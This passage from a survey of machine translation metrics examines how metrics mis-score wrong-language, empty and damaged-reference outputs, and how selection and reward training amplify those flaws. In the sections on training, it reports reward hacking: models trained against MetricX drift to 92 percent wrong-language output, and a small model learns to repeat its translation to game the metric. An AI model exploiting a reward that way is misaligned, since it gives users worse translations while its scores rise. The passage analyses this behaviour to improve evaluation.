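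MetricX-24-Hybrid had this training and still gave empty outputs middling to high scores in MSLC24. The two findings are compatible because Juraska and colleagues tested only the order of two scores. A metric can score an empty output in the middle of its range and still score a good translation of the same sentence higher. Such a metric is adequate for choosing between those two outputs, but its scores for empty outputs are a problem for anyone who averages scores over a test set or discards every output below a fixed score.

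The punctuation column shows that extra examples don't always help. None of the artificial examples is in the wrong language, since even the unrelated sentences are in the requested one. The experiments therefore directly support the explanation for empty outputs, but for wrong-language text it is still an inference.

Another experiment by Zouhar and colleagues makes that inference more plausible. They put the year of the competition in front of each translation in COMET's training data. Translations from 2019 had an average human rating of 0.721, and those from 2021 had 0.749. The retrained metric gave the same test translations an average of 0.737 with "2019" in front and 0.749 with "2021". It had learned to use the year because the year correlated with the ratings, even though it doesn't measure the quality of an individual translation. If wrong-language outputs with low ratings are almost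 absent from the data, COMET has no comparable pattern to learn a penalty from.

### Japanese to Chinese

In 2024, Knowles and colleagues had only five Japanese-to-Chinese translation items with mixed and wrong-language output, while *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) has 18. The wrong-language output is in English, and the mixed output combines English and Chinese, similar to how bilingual people switch between languages. The Japanese source and the Chinese reference are both translations of the English, so the wrong-language output is the original news text and contains no translation errors.

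| Metric | Uses a reference? | Mixture scored higher | English scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and COMET-22 | yes | 18 | 0 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 2 | 16 |
| mr7.2.1 | no | 18 | 0 |
| Polycand-2 | no | 17 | 1 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 1 | 17 |
| UvA-MT | no | 1 | 17 |

COMET-22 gave the mixture the higher score every time, although it had done so on only three of the ten German and Spanish items. The Chinese parts of the mixture overlap with the reference, whereas the German parts came from a different translation. COMET-22 also lowers scores much more for distant languages than for similar ones.

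The result for MetricX-25 is more surprising, because its input contains a Chinese reference and names Chinese as the language of the translation. Juraska and colleagues added the language names to help with copied text and dialects, but their artificial training examples don't include translations into the wrong language. If the named language nearly always matches the text in training, the metric can't learn what a mismatch means. However, MSLC25 doesn't compare the English with a complete Chinese translation, so MetricX-25 might rank those two correctly.

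Two reference-free metrics gave the mixture the higher score. Polycand-2 builds on COMET and also takes two other systems' translations of the same source as input. If those are in Chinese, they indicate the requested language much as a reference would. mr7.2.1 prompts the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Prompting a language model doesn't guarantee this result, since GEMBA-ESA, which also prompts one, scored the English higher on all five items in 2024.

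Little changed for the older metrics between 2024 and 2025. CometKiwi scored the mixture higher on none of the five items in 2024 and one of the 18 in 2025. MetricX did so on one of five and then two of 18, despite its new language labels. The larger test makes it unlikely that the earlier results were due to chance, but it still uses only one type of mixture and one language pair.

Empty outputs also remained a problem. MetricX-25 gave them scores around the middle of its range, and mr7.2.1 scored some missing sentences in the upper half of its range. UvA-MT, which scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to its words, gave very low scores to most empty outputs. But it rated a system whose output was almost entirely nonsense about as highly as the strong systems at WMT.

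### British or American, Spain or Latin America

Translation requests increasingly specify a region as well as a language. MSLC25 tests this with 20 Czech sentences, each with two English translations that differ only in British or American spelling. Knowles and colleagues submitted every pair three times, once each with the target language given as British English, American English and just English.

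The label did not change which spelling any metric scored higher. COMETKiwi scored each spelling higher nine times and gave two ties. Polycand-2 scored the American spelling higher in 16 of 20 cases, while mr7.2.1 gave 11 ties and scored the British spelling higher in seven of the other nine. Polycand-2 would therefore usually score the wrong spelling higher for a British client, although a spelling difference is a far smaller fault than a text in another language.

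MSLC24 had a similar test with eight words that differ between Spain and Latin America, such as "ordenador" and "computadora" for "computer". WMT had asked for Latin American Spanish, but the reference-free metrics scored the Latin American word higher in only one to five of the eight cases. GEMBA-ESA did so only once, but it tied the two words at a perfect 100 in the other seven cases. For "peanut butter", MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE reversed its ranking when it scored the same pair again.

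The data format in WMT's *Task description* for challenge sets has a target-language field that can include a country, as in "de_DE" for German in Germany, so metrics could now take the region into account.

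## References that are themselves damaged

The tests described so far damage the translation and treat the reference as correct. But human translators also make mistakes, so a reference-based metric may give a good translation a lower score because it disagrees with a bad reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) studied this by damaging the reference and keeping the translation the same.

### How good human references are now

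In WMT's MQM evaluations, annotators mark errors in the human reference as they do in the systems' outputs, so the reference is ranked too. Kim and colleagues collected these ratings for 2022 to 2024. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in the first two years, but in none of the three in 2024. That year it came 2nd of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and 8th of 15 from English to Spanish, and the two references from English to German came 6th and 9th of 19.

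The best systems' average penalty per segment was only 0.13 to 0.43 points lower than the reference's, and a single minor error adds 1 point. Three language pairs are also a small sample. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human reference was in the winning cluster (the group of top systems that the ratings can't reliably tell apart) in seven of the 11 pairs that people evaluated that year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for only six of 15 pairs, though the languages had changed and the organisers had chosen harder texts.

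Annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. Part of this spread comes from how strict the annotators were, since the pairs with the highest shares also had the most errors in machine outputs. Small slips such as typos were the most common errors Kim and colleagues counted, at about 143 per 1,000 segments. Added content occurred about 22 times per 1,000 segments and leftover source text about 20 times.

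The evidence on how much such flaws matter is mixed. *In the Blind* contrasts two findings: Markus Freitag and others (2023) found that poor references can badly hurt metrics, while Nitika Mathur and others (2020) found that reference quality made little difference. A reference's wording matters as well as its accuracy. Existing references tend to follow the source's phrasing, and when Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) had linguists paraphrase them, metrics agreed better with human judgement. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found that mixing references from better and worse translation vendors can also help.

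References are now often machine-made. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) promised references for only some language pairs, and all of these references were machine translations that people had post-edited or a program had selected. Such references can contain errors made by the systems that produced them.

### Seven kinds of damage

REBEAL uses 705 English segments from WMT24++, a version of WMT's 2024 test texts with post-edited references in many languages. Kim and colleagues took the German, Chinese and Korean references and damaged them in seven ways:

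- they reversed or deleted letters in some words;
- they replaced parts of the reference with words from the English source;
- they replaced the reference with a translation into one of the other two languages;
- they replaced it with a neighbouring segment from the same document;
- they added a neighbouring segment to the end;
- they reversed the meaning by adding or removing a negation;
- they swapped names for other names of the same kind.

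The language model GPT-5.5 wrote the negations and suggested the new names, and simple rules produced the other changes. For each language, two native speakers compared 300 damaged references with the clean versions. They preferred the clean version in 99.8 percent of cases and judged the rest ties.

Each metric scores the same translation twice, once with the clean reference and once with the damaged one. The violation rate is the share of segments in which the damaged reference leads to the higher score. The robustness gap is the average of

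score with clean reference − score with damaged reference

Suppose a metric gives four translations scores of 80, 75, 90 and 60 with clean references, and 70, 78, 60 and 61 with damaged ones. Two of the four scores rise, so the violation rate is 0.50. The gap is the average drop in score, (10 − 3 + 30 − 1) / 4 = 9 points. For MetricX, where lower scores are better, Kim and colleagues reverse the sign first.

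Kim and colleagues want a violation rate near 0 and a positive gap. The second goal is odd because the translation hasn't changed, so its score shouldn't either. They themselves call a metric robust when its score reflects how well the translation fits the source. A metric completely unaffected by the damage would have a gap of 0, as any reference-free metric does automatically. The gap is therefore easier to interpret as the number of points a translation loses only because its reference was damaged.

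The table shows averages over the three languages. chrF runs from 0 to 100, XCOMET from 0 to 1 and MetricX from 0 to 25.

| Damage to the reference | chrF: rate | chrF: gap | XCOMET-XXL: rate | XCOMET-XXL: gap | MetricX-24-XXL: rate | MetricX-24-XXL: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.00 | 19.7 | 0.02 | 0.326 | 0.01 | 8.10 |
| Source copy | 0.01 | 25.5 | 0.01 | 0.368 | 0.01 | 9.56 |
| Wrong language | 0.00 | 40.0 | 0.12 | 0.176 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
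| Unrelated sentence | 0.00 | 26.9 | 0.04 | 0.463 | 0.04 | 7.11 |
| Added sentence | 0.00 | 13.0 | 0.03 | 0.123 | 0.00 | 7.23 |
| Reversed negation | 0.06 | 5.3 | 0.07 | 0.073 | 0.04 | 1.16 |
| Swapped names | 0.98 | −43.3 | 0.27 | 0.060 | 0.23 | 1.18 |

Copying source text into the reference almost never raised a score, so both learned metrics do very well by violation rate. But the same translation lost 9.56 of MetricX's 25 points on average. Even when English made up only 30 percent of the reference, the translation lost 8.07 points, more than the 5 that MQM deducts for a major error in the translation itself. The copied words are also unusually easy to notice. One damaged German reference begins "runtime sie aufgeladen charge, hours.", with English words scattered through it. A human translator is more likely to leave a whole phrase untranslated.

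The small gaps for reversed negations could mean that the metric used the source and gave the reference less weight, or that it was barely sensitive to the negation. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### When the reference is in another language

Kim and colleagues count the wrong-language results as a weakness of learned metrics. chrF's violation rate is 0.00, while XCOMET's is 0.12 and MetricX's is 0.14. MetricX also deducts only 0.78 points for a reference in another language, compared with 7.11 for an unrelated sentence in the right language. Kim and colleagues suggest that the multilingual encoders make the metrics penalize wrong-language references too lightly.

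But a reference in another language still carries the meaning. For the English source "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours," the wrong-language version replaces the German reference with a Chinese sentence that means nearly the same thing. The unrelated version replaces it with a German remark about a feature that gives birds some privacy. Someone who reads both languages could use the Chinese sentence to check a German translation, but the remark about birds would be useless. It is therefore reasonable for a metric to use the Chinese reference, and 0.78 is the smallest unearned loss in MetricX's column. chrF gets its perfect violation rate by taking 40 points off good translations.

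The violation rates are less worrying for the same reason. When a change of reference barely moves the scores, some will rise. On long texts, XCOMET is less tolerant of wrong-language references than its average score suggests. In German, its scores with such a reference fell from 0.83 on the shortest segments to 0.24 on the longest.

Accepting such a reference, though, conflicts with catching a translation into the wrong language. If the output is in German and the reference in Chinese, either could be at fault, depending on which language the user wanted. MetricX-24 and XCOMET can't tell which, because their input doesn't name the requested language. MetricX's small deduction is therefore appropriate if the user wanted German, but too small if the user wanted Chinese.

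Wrong-language references may also be very rare. Kim and colleagues found possible cases in four of the nine WMT reference sets, but they had not validated the rule they used, and it may have picked up untranslated fragments instead.

### Names that raise the score

Swapped names produced the highest violation rates, and Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects the swaps. But a change of names alone doesn't easily explain the chrF figures, since a new name should usually reduce the overlap that chrF measures.

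If the reference is "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" and the translation is "Vicente Siso's painting is on display", they share four words. Replacing Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso in the reference leaves two. A swap should raise the overlap only if the new name is closer to the one in the translation. Yet chrF rose in 98 percent of segments, by 43.3 points on average. A sign error wouldn't explain this, because changing a few names shouldn't lower the score by 43 points either.

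The rise was also largest in the third of segments with the fewest names to swap, at 49.3 points, compared with 32.5 in the third with the most. We would expect this if Kim and colleagues had swapped the names in the translation being scored, or in a very similar text, instead of in the clean reference. The damaged reference would then be nearly a copy of the translation, and each extra swap would slightly reduce the overlap.

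One of their published examples supports this explanation. For the sentence about the 4-hour runtime, the two German references are:

- **Clean:** "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden."
- **Names swapped:** "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden."

The second is a different sentence that shares only three words with the first, and the English source contains no name. According to the appendix, the program spaCy finds the names and GPT-5.5 suggests replacements, which could not turn the first sentence into the second. Perhaps another translation began "Voll aufgeladen" ("fully charged") and spaCy wrongly labelled "Voll" as a name. The native speakers' check would not have revealed the problem, because they only had to say which version was better. Kim and colleagues don't say which system produced the translations that the metrics scored, so readers can't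 compare the two texts.

However, an experiment with a translation model suggests that the references with swapped names were worded much like the clean ones. Kim and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to translate each source with either a clean or a damaged reference in the prompt, then measured the word edit distance between the two outputs. The distance was 7.9 percent for swapped names and 30 to 33 percent for the other kinds of damage. If the swapped references had been worded quite differently from the clean ones, the outputs should have differed more. A direct comparison of each swapped reference with its clean version would settle the question.

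Kim and colleagues take the experiment as a sign that metrics could learn to discount wrong names, since a translation model already does. They think the model followed the reference in the other six cases. But a reference with a reversed negation moved the output 23.6 points away from the clean reference, about as far as an unrelated sentence did (24.0). If the model had followed that reference, its output would have changed little beyond the negation. The similar figures make more sense if the model ignored all six kinds of damaged reference and produced its own translation.

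Until someone checks the items, the name-swap results can't show how well a metric detects a wrong name in a reference. Kim and colleagues stress that the violation rate is highest with the fewest names, at 0.38 for XCOMET and 0.30 for MetricX, and that 87 percent of WMT reference segments with a name error have exactly one. But references copied from the translation would produce the same pattern. Copying would also make the learned metrics look better, because XCOMET and MetricX usually lowered the score even though the wording had moved closer to the translation. The evidence from ACES that metrics penalize wrong names in translations too lightly doesn't depend on the name-swap results.

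### Changes in the ranking of systems

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems using clean references and again using damaged ones. The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of systems changed order for German, Chinese and Korean.

| Metric | Swapped names | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 7, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 1 |
| BERTScore | 6, 7, 5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| UniTE | 4, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 3 |
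| MetricX-24-XXL | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 4 |

The other five kinds of damage changed the order of at most two pairs. Kim and colleagues write that contamination can change which system comes first, but they publish only these counts. They compare each ranking with the one from clean references, not with human judgement, so some of the changes may involve systems that are about equally good. As before, if the swapped references in the name-swap column came from one system's translations, they would favour that system and any others with similar wording, which alone could reorder the ranking.

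chrF's stability is surprising too. A Chinese reference has almost nothing in common with a German translation except numbers and a few names, but chrF put all nine systems in the same order as it did with German references. Unrelated sentences hardly disturbed the rankings either. This would be easier to understand if most references had stayed clean, but the paper describes no such mixture. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that chrF can rank systems with references in the wrong language.

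### Errors that nobody planted

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with real errors, using WMT's 2024 data, which has two human translations of each English-to-German segment. They treated one translation as the output and the other as the reference, and kept the 288 segments in which the output had no marked error. The reference was also free of errors in 73 of these and flawed in the other 215.

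Segments with flawed references had an average chrF score of 52.2, compared with 59.9 for the other segments, and an average XCOMET score of 0.910, compared with 0.961. COMETKiwi, which never receives the reference, also scored them lower, at 0.895 compared with 0.963. These segments therefore differ in some other way, perhaps by being harder to translate, and XCOMET's drop is no larger than one would expect from that difference.

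Kim and colleagues put more weight on the correlation with MQM ratings. It fell from 0.14 to −0.16 for chrF, from 0.32 to 0.25 for XCOMET and from 0.34 to 0.27 for COMETKiwi, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for MetricX. They describe chrF as beginning to prefer the segments where the reference is wrong. However, it is unclear which ratings they used. The output has no marked errors in any of the 288 segments, so ratings of the output would all be the same and couldn't correlate with anything. In 73 of the segments, the reference has no marked errors either. Until it is clear which ratings were used, these correlations add little to the main experiment.

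### Adding a score that ignores the reference

XCOMET and MetricX each have a similar reference-free version, whose score can't be affected by damage to the reference. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of combining the two scores, which might seem to offer some protection against such damage.

The first was to average the scores. Let M be the score with the clean reference, M′ the score with the damaged one and Q the twin's score. The difference between the two averages is

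(M + Q)/2 − (M′ + Q)/2 = (M − M′)/2

Q cancels out, which halves the gap but keeps its sign the same in every segment, so the violation rate doesn't change.

Taking the lower of the two scores reduced XCOMET's violation rate on swapped names from 0.38 to 0.21. But the twin's score was lower in 55 to 80 percent of segments, and in those cases the method discards the reference, along with any useful information in it.

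The third idea was to treat a large difference between the two scores as a warning that the reference is damaged. This worked for copied source text and unrelated sentences. When a damaged and a clean reference were picked at random, the damaged one had the larger difference 85 to 88 percent of the time. For XCOMET with swapped names, the figure was 52 percent, barely better than chance.

Kim and colleagues conclude that neither score contains the information needed to detect a wrong name, and that only different training can fix the problem. They suggest training reference-based metrics to check that names in the translation match those in the source. Their argument about averaging is sound for any kind of damage. The 52 percent is less conclusive, because when a swapped reference is almost a copy of the translation, its wording would raise XCOMET's score and its names would lower it, and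 the two effects could cancel out. For damage that the comparison does detect, Kim and colleagues recommend publishing the twin's score next to the reference-based one, so that developers can inspect the segments where the two disagree.

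## Metrics used to select outputs and train translation systems

In most of the tests so far, a metric scored existing translations. Developers also use metrics to decide what a system outputs. They either use the metric to choose among several translations of a sentence or train the system to produce translations that the metric scores highly. If the metric overrates translations with a rare error, both methods make that error more common. Amrhein and Sennrich used this effect to find weaknesses in COMET.

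### Picking the best of twenty

Suppose a system translates a sentence into Kazakh 20 times, but one of the translations is in Russian. The metric ranks the 19 Kazakh translations correctly but scores the Russian one highest. Of the 190 possible pairs, it misorders only the 19 that include the Russian translation. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 171/190, or 90 percent, which is far higher than that of real metrics, but it still selects the Russian translation.

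Now suppose that 1 percent of the system's translations are in Russian. The chance that a set of 20 contains at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

If the metric always scores Russian outputs highest, 18 percent of the selected translations will be in Russian, compared with 1 percent under random selection. With 100 candidates per sentence, the share would be 63 percent.

The metric can often rank the Russian first without overrating it every time. If the scores of the Kazakh translations follow a bell curve and a Russian one gets an undeserved bonus of one standard deviation, a single Russian candidate among 20 gets the highest score 23 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With a bonus of two standard deviations, it does so 56 percent of the time.

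Selecting outputs with a metric helps remove errors that the metric detects. If a metric always scored Russian outputs lowest, one would be selected only if all 20 candidates were in Russian. Selection therefore usually improves translations, and the errors that remain tend to be ones the metric doesn't detect.

### Russian in place of Kazakh

WMT's 2026 competition had no human references for ten of its language pairs. *In the Blind*, published in September 2026, describes how a team built machine-made substitutes for these pairs and six others. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under up to five prompts each, giving 26 combinations of model and prompt. The team's first selector ranked the candidates for each document by MetricX-24 and again by CometKiwi-XL, both without a reference, and kept the candidate with the best average rank.

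The team then ran a language identifier, a program that recognises the language of a text, over the 3,277 winning translations. It labelled 154 of them, or 4.7 percent, as in the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian translations that the identifier had mistaken for Malay, so the true number is about 145. The table also shows how many wrong-language translations remained after three attempts to fix the problem.

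| Requested language | Documents | First selector | Cross-reference selection | Post-editing | Language penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Indonesian (identifier's mistakes) | 198 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| All others | 2,485 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3,277 | 154 | 87 | 19 | 0 |

Of the 54 winners that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The selector chose Ukrainian 50 times and Russian 13 times in place of Belarusian. Belarusian is closely related to both, so those cases resemble the Spanish and Catalan items in ACES. But Kazakh is a Turkic language, unrelated to Russian, and Armenian has its own alphabet. All three languages have a neighbouring language with far more training text. Models probably switch to that language more often and also translate into it better,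 which leaves fewer errors for the metric to find.

In one case, the source was a transcript of film dialogue, and the prompt named Kazakh as the target language at both the beginning and the end. EuroLLM-22B answered in fluent Russian. On MetricX-24, where lower is better, the Russian output scored 1.65 and a Kazakh translation by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.58. The Russian output also had the best CometKiwi and XCOMET scores, so no weighting of the three metrics would have rejected it.

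Selection only partly explains the Kazakh figures, because some of the models could hardly write the language. HY-MT1.5, a dedicated translation model, produced text in the wrong script for 187 of the 198 Kazakh documents, and the team left such failures in the pool because the selector was supposed to reject them. Still, the best closed model alone produced only 24 documents labelled as wrong-language, while choosing among all 26 combinations by metric gave more than six times as many.

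### Comparing the candidates, or editing the winner

Cross-reference selection is small-scale MBR decoding in which reference-based COMET compares only the first selector's three best candidates. It left 87 documents labelled as wrong-language, or 74 excluding the Indonesian ones. The method can work when two of the three candidates are in Kazakh. When two are in Russian, each raises the other's score, so the method tends to reject the Kazakh one. When all three are in Russian, there is no Kazakh candidate to select.

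For post-editing, the team gave GPT-5.5 the source and the three best candidates with their scores, and asked it to correct the best one. Two early prompts left 21 and 24 of the wrong-language documents uncorrected. The final prompt, which named the requested language and the similar language a model might confuse it with, left 19, of which 18 were the language identifier's mistakes on Indonesian. GPT-5.5 changed more than 98 percent of the documents, even though fewer than 5 percent had the error it was meant to fix.

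The selector that the team finally used ranks candidates by MetricX alone and subtracts a penalty for the wrong language:

final score = standardised MetricX score − 3 × identifier's confidence

The penalty applies only if the identifier detects a language other than the requested one. In the film dialogue, it lowered the Russian output's score from 0.82 to −2.18, so the Kazakh translation was selected with 0.71. The identifier found no wrong-language documents among the newly selected outputs, but it would have missed any that it had already failed to penalise. Correct Indonesian translations lost points whenever the identifier misclassified them as Malay.

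Without the penalty, the same selector chose 162 documents in the wrong language, but the average MetricX score of its choices was about 0.05 points better on the 25-point scale. A developer who looked only at that average would have had a reason to remove the penalty.

Selecting outputs by metric score can also favour copied text. Bawden and Sagot list 38 Czech outputs, with their scores, for the sentence about politics with stretched-out words that they gave to the WMT 2025 systems. The four that CometKiwi scored highest all kept some version of "The Discouuurrrse" in English, and the top one, from the translation model NLLB, also kept "moooorrreeee poollliitte". In this one case, selecting by CometKiwi would have produced a half-translated post, whereas MetricX-24 would have selected an ordinary Czech translation.

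### Training on the winners

Training on selected outputs adds a feedback loop, because the outputs selected in each round change the candidates in the next. Suppose 1 percent of a system's outputs are in the wrong language, and the metric selects the highest-scoring of eight candidates and always scores wrong-language outputs highest. About 8 percent of the selected outputs are then in the wrong language. If the system learns to produce wrong-language outputs at the same rate, their share of the selected outputs rises to 47 percent in the next round and 99 percent in the round after that. Real systems learn more slowly, but the error can still stay rare for a while and then spread quickly.

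*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained systems in this way with reference-free metrics. In each round, a system produced eight translations of each of 1,024 sentences, then trained on the translation of each sentence that the metric scored highest. The method needs no human translations, so it is attractive for languages that have few. The study tested three metrics and two base models, one of them NLLB, on two groups of languages.

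COMET-QE can score wrong translations above correct ones. For a Chinese phrase meaning "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", it gave the correct English translation a score of 2.84, a German translation 4.58, and an English translation with five invented rules about responsible drinking 5.60. Wrong-language outputs and invented content were both rare early in training and then increased sharply.

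The worst result came from training NLLB to translate between Ukrainian and either English or Czech, with COMET-QE as the reward. He et al. checked the outputs with two reference-based metrics, COMET-22 and BLEURT-20. The table shows both scores before training, after training without a penalty, and after training with one.

| Direction | COMET: before | COMET: after | COMET: with penalty | BLEURT: before | BLEURT: after | BLEURT: with penalty |
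|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

BLEURT fell by 18 points on average while COMET rose by 2.4. He et al. read the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors. From Czech to Ukrainian, COMET scored the damaged system above the repaired one. COMET-22 deducts little when one Slavic language replaces another, so it was a poor check on a system trained with a related metric. BLEURT had done much better on the wrong-language items in ACES.

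The repair rejects a candidate, however high its score, if a language identifier finds the wrong language or if the output is far too long or too short for its source. He et al. count source copies as wrong-language errors. They applied the language and length rules together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

The collapse did not occur with LLaMA-2, the other base model, which reached almost the same BLEURT score on these language pairs without the penalty (69.6) as with it (69.5). Professional translators compared the repaired LLaMA-2 system with the one He and colleagues had started from, and judged the new translation at least as good in 92.5 percent of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3 percent from Chinese to English. He and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for Ukrainian and Czech, where the damage had been worst.

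### From 8 percent wrong-language output to 92

The largest documented failure of this kind involved a newer metric, MetricX-24. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used its reference-free mode as the reward when training language models to translate with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A wrong-language output could therefore become more common if it scored above average, even if it wasn't the highest-scoring of the eight.

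LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca answered in the wrong language 7.67 percent of the time before this training and 92.43 percent of the time afterwards. One would expect this from a reward that doesn't take the requested language into account.

Some of these outputs may be copies or near-copies of the source. Liu and colleagues describe models that repeated the source sentence or paraphrased it in English instead of translating it into Chinese. MetricX gave one such paraphrase a penalty of only 3.08 out of 25 and gave a Korean translation of the same sentence 2.36. The 92.43 percent figure covers every output in the wrong language, so it doesn't separate English paraphrases from translations into a third language.

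A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation twice in every output. MetricX-24 accepts a reference in the same string as the translation, and Liu and colleagues think the metric treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The larger models didn't repeat their translations.

To fix the reward, Liu and colleagues added two checks:

reward = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

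reward = −MetricX score + 20 × word alignment, otherwise

The word alignment score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if most words in the output have a counterpart in the source and vice versa, so it penalises both additions and omissions. But copied words are easy to match, so the score could reward leftover source text. Liu and colleagues therefore use an additional language identifier to find and mask passages in another language before computing the score.

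The table shows the effect of each part on LLaMAX. spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words, and the XCOMET score is zero for every wrong-language output. Both scores are averages for translation from seven languages.

| | Before training | MetricX only | With language check | With language check and word alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, percent | 7.67 | 92.43 | 3.96 | 4.44 |
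| Average length in tokens (references: 62) | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 |
| spBLEU | 15.73 | 1.47 | 12.38 | 18.11 |
| XCOMET | 65.73 | 0.01 | 70.84 | 70.25 |

The language check removed nearly all of the wrong-language output. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the final system's translation in 42 percent of cases and the original system's in 24 percent. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 percent.

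### Over-optimisation in the right language

Wrong-language output is a special case of over-optimisation, in which a metric's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. Fixing the output language doesn't remove the general problem. With only the language check, LLaMAX's XCOMET score rose by about 5 points, but its spBLEU fell by more than 3. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to overlong translations, but length can't be the whole reason, since the outputs before training were slightly longer and had a higher spBLEU.

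It is also unclear which of the two metrics is more reliable here. As Liu and colleagues raised the weight of word alignment from 0 to 20, spBLEU improved from 12.9 to 19.7, but the MetricX penalty, now computed with references, worsened from 4.4 to 5.3. They had good reason to trust spBLEU, since the training hadn't optimised it, but BLEU agrees with human raters less well than MetricX does on ordinary translations. The human comparison doesn't show which metric is right, because it didn't include the version with only the language check.

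Human ratings of the substitute references in *In the Blind* give clearer evidence that the selector chose worse translations. These references were in the right language, because the language penalty had already removed the wrong-language winners. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100. References by GPT-5.5 or Gemini came within 2 points of the strongest systems in the competition, while those by open models specialised in translation were 14 to 17 points worse. Gemini's own translations scored about the same on both groups of documents, so the second group wasn't harder to translate.

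The likely reason is that good candidates are hard to tell apart. On human ratings from 2025, MetricX, CometKiwi and XCOMET each agreed with people on only 56 to 58 percent of pairs of translations. When agreement is that close to chance, even a small bias towards one kind of system can decide many of a metric's choices. Yan and others (2023) found a different weakness in BLEURT, which gives high scores to some sentences, called universal translations, that are unrelated to the source or the reference.

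The substitute references were still useful for ranking systems. On the 1,363 segments that also had a human reference, chrF's ranking of 30 systems agreed with the human raters' ranking about as well when it used the substitutes (a Kendall's tau of 0.83) as when it used the human references (0.82). But GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23 percent of the substitutes, got the highest chrF score, while human raters ranked it eighth.

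### Which systems people get to judge

WMT receives more systems than it can pay people to evaluate, so in 2024 and 2025 it used metrics to choose which ones people would evaluate. In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) combined MetricX-23-XL, with a reference, and CometKiwi-DA-XL, without one. They rescaled each metric's scores for a language pair so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems, then averaged the two to get a score called AutoRank. They excluded closed systems outside the top third, open systems outside the top two thirds, and everything below the first gap of more than 1.5 points. They aimed to leave 10 to 15 systems per language pair.

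Kocmi and colleagues chose CometKiwi because a bad reference can't affect its scores, and MetricX because it should penalise translations into the wrong language. MetricX was a weak safeguard for similar languages, since MetricX-23 had been right on only about a quarter of the wrong-language items in ACES, even with a reference. They also warn that systems trained or tuned with COMET or MetricX would get artificially high scores.

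Knowles and colleagues objected to the procedure because metrics closely related to these two had given high scores to empty outputs. They didn't show that any system had gained or lost a place in the human evaluation for this reason. A system that metrics overrate will usually lose its advantage once people judge it. The greater risk is to a good system that metrics underrate, because people may never judge it, and its AutoRank then becomes its official result.

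In 2025, 36 teams took part. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, AutoRank averaged five scores for most language pairs: MetricX-24 and XCOMET with a reference, CometKiwi without one, and ratings from GPT-4.1 and Command A, two language models whose prompt named the requested language. Four of the five scores were therefore based partly on information about that language, compared with one of two the year before. The organisers also changed the scaling so that a very poor system would no longer shrink the differences between the others' scores. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the learned metrics work, they used only chrF++.

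The list for human evaluation started with the eight best constrained systems, which had to be small and open. The best remaining systems then filled the list, usually up to a total of 18. The organisers acknowledge that the learned metrics tend to agree with one another, so adding more of them gives limited protection. Some teams had also used the same language model prompt as a reward in training, which weakens the new safeguard.

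The two kinds of metric could disagree sharply. For English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked eighth. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher on CometKiwi (0.658 against 0.552), but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when GPT-4.1 did the scoring (84.5 against 75.0). Both went on to human evaluation despite the disagreement.

Tuning to a metric doesn't guarantee a high rank. Bawden and Sagot marked seven WMT 2025 systems whose developers said they had used reference-free metrics in some way. On the Reddit posts, one came fourth of 56, another came 18th, and the other five ranked between 30th and 39th. One of the seven, Kaze-MT, ranked 9th on MetricX and 52nd on CometKiwi, so its chance of reaching human raters would have depended heavily on which metric the organisers used.

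## Attempts to repair the metrics

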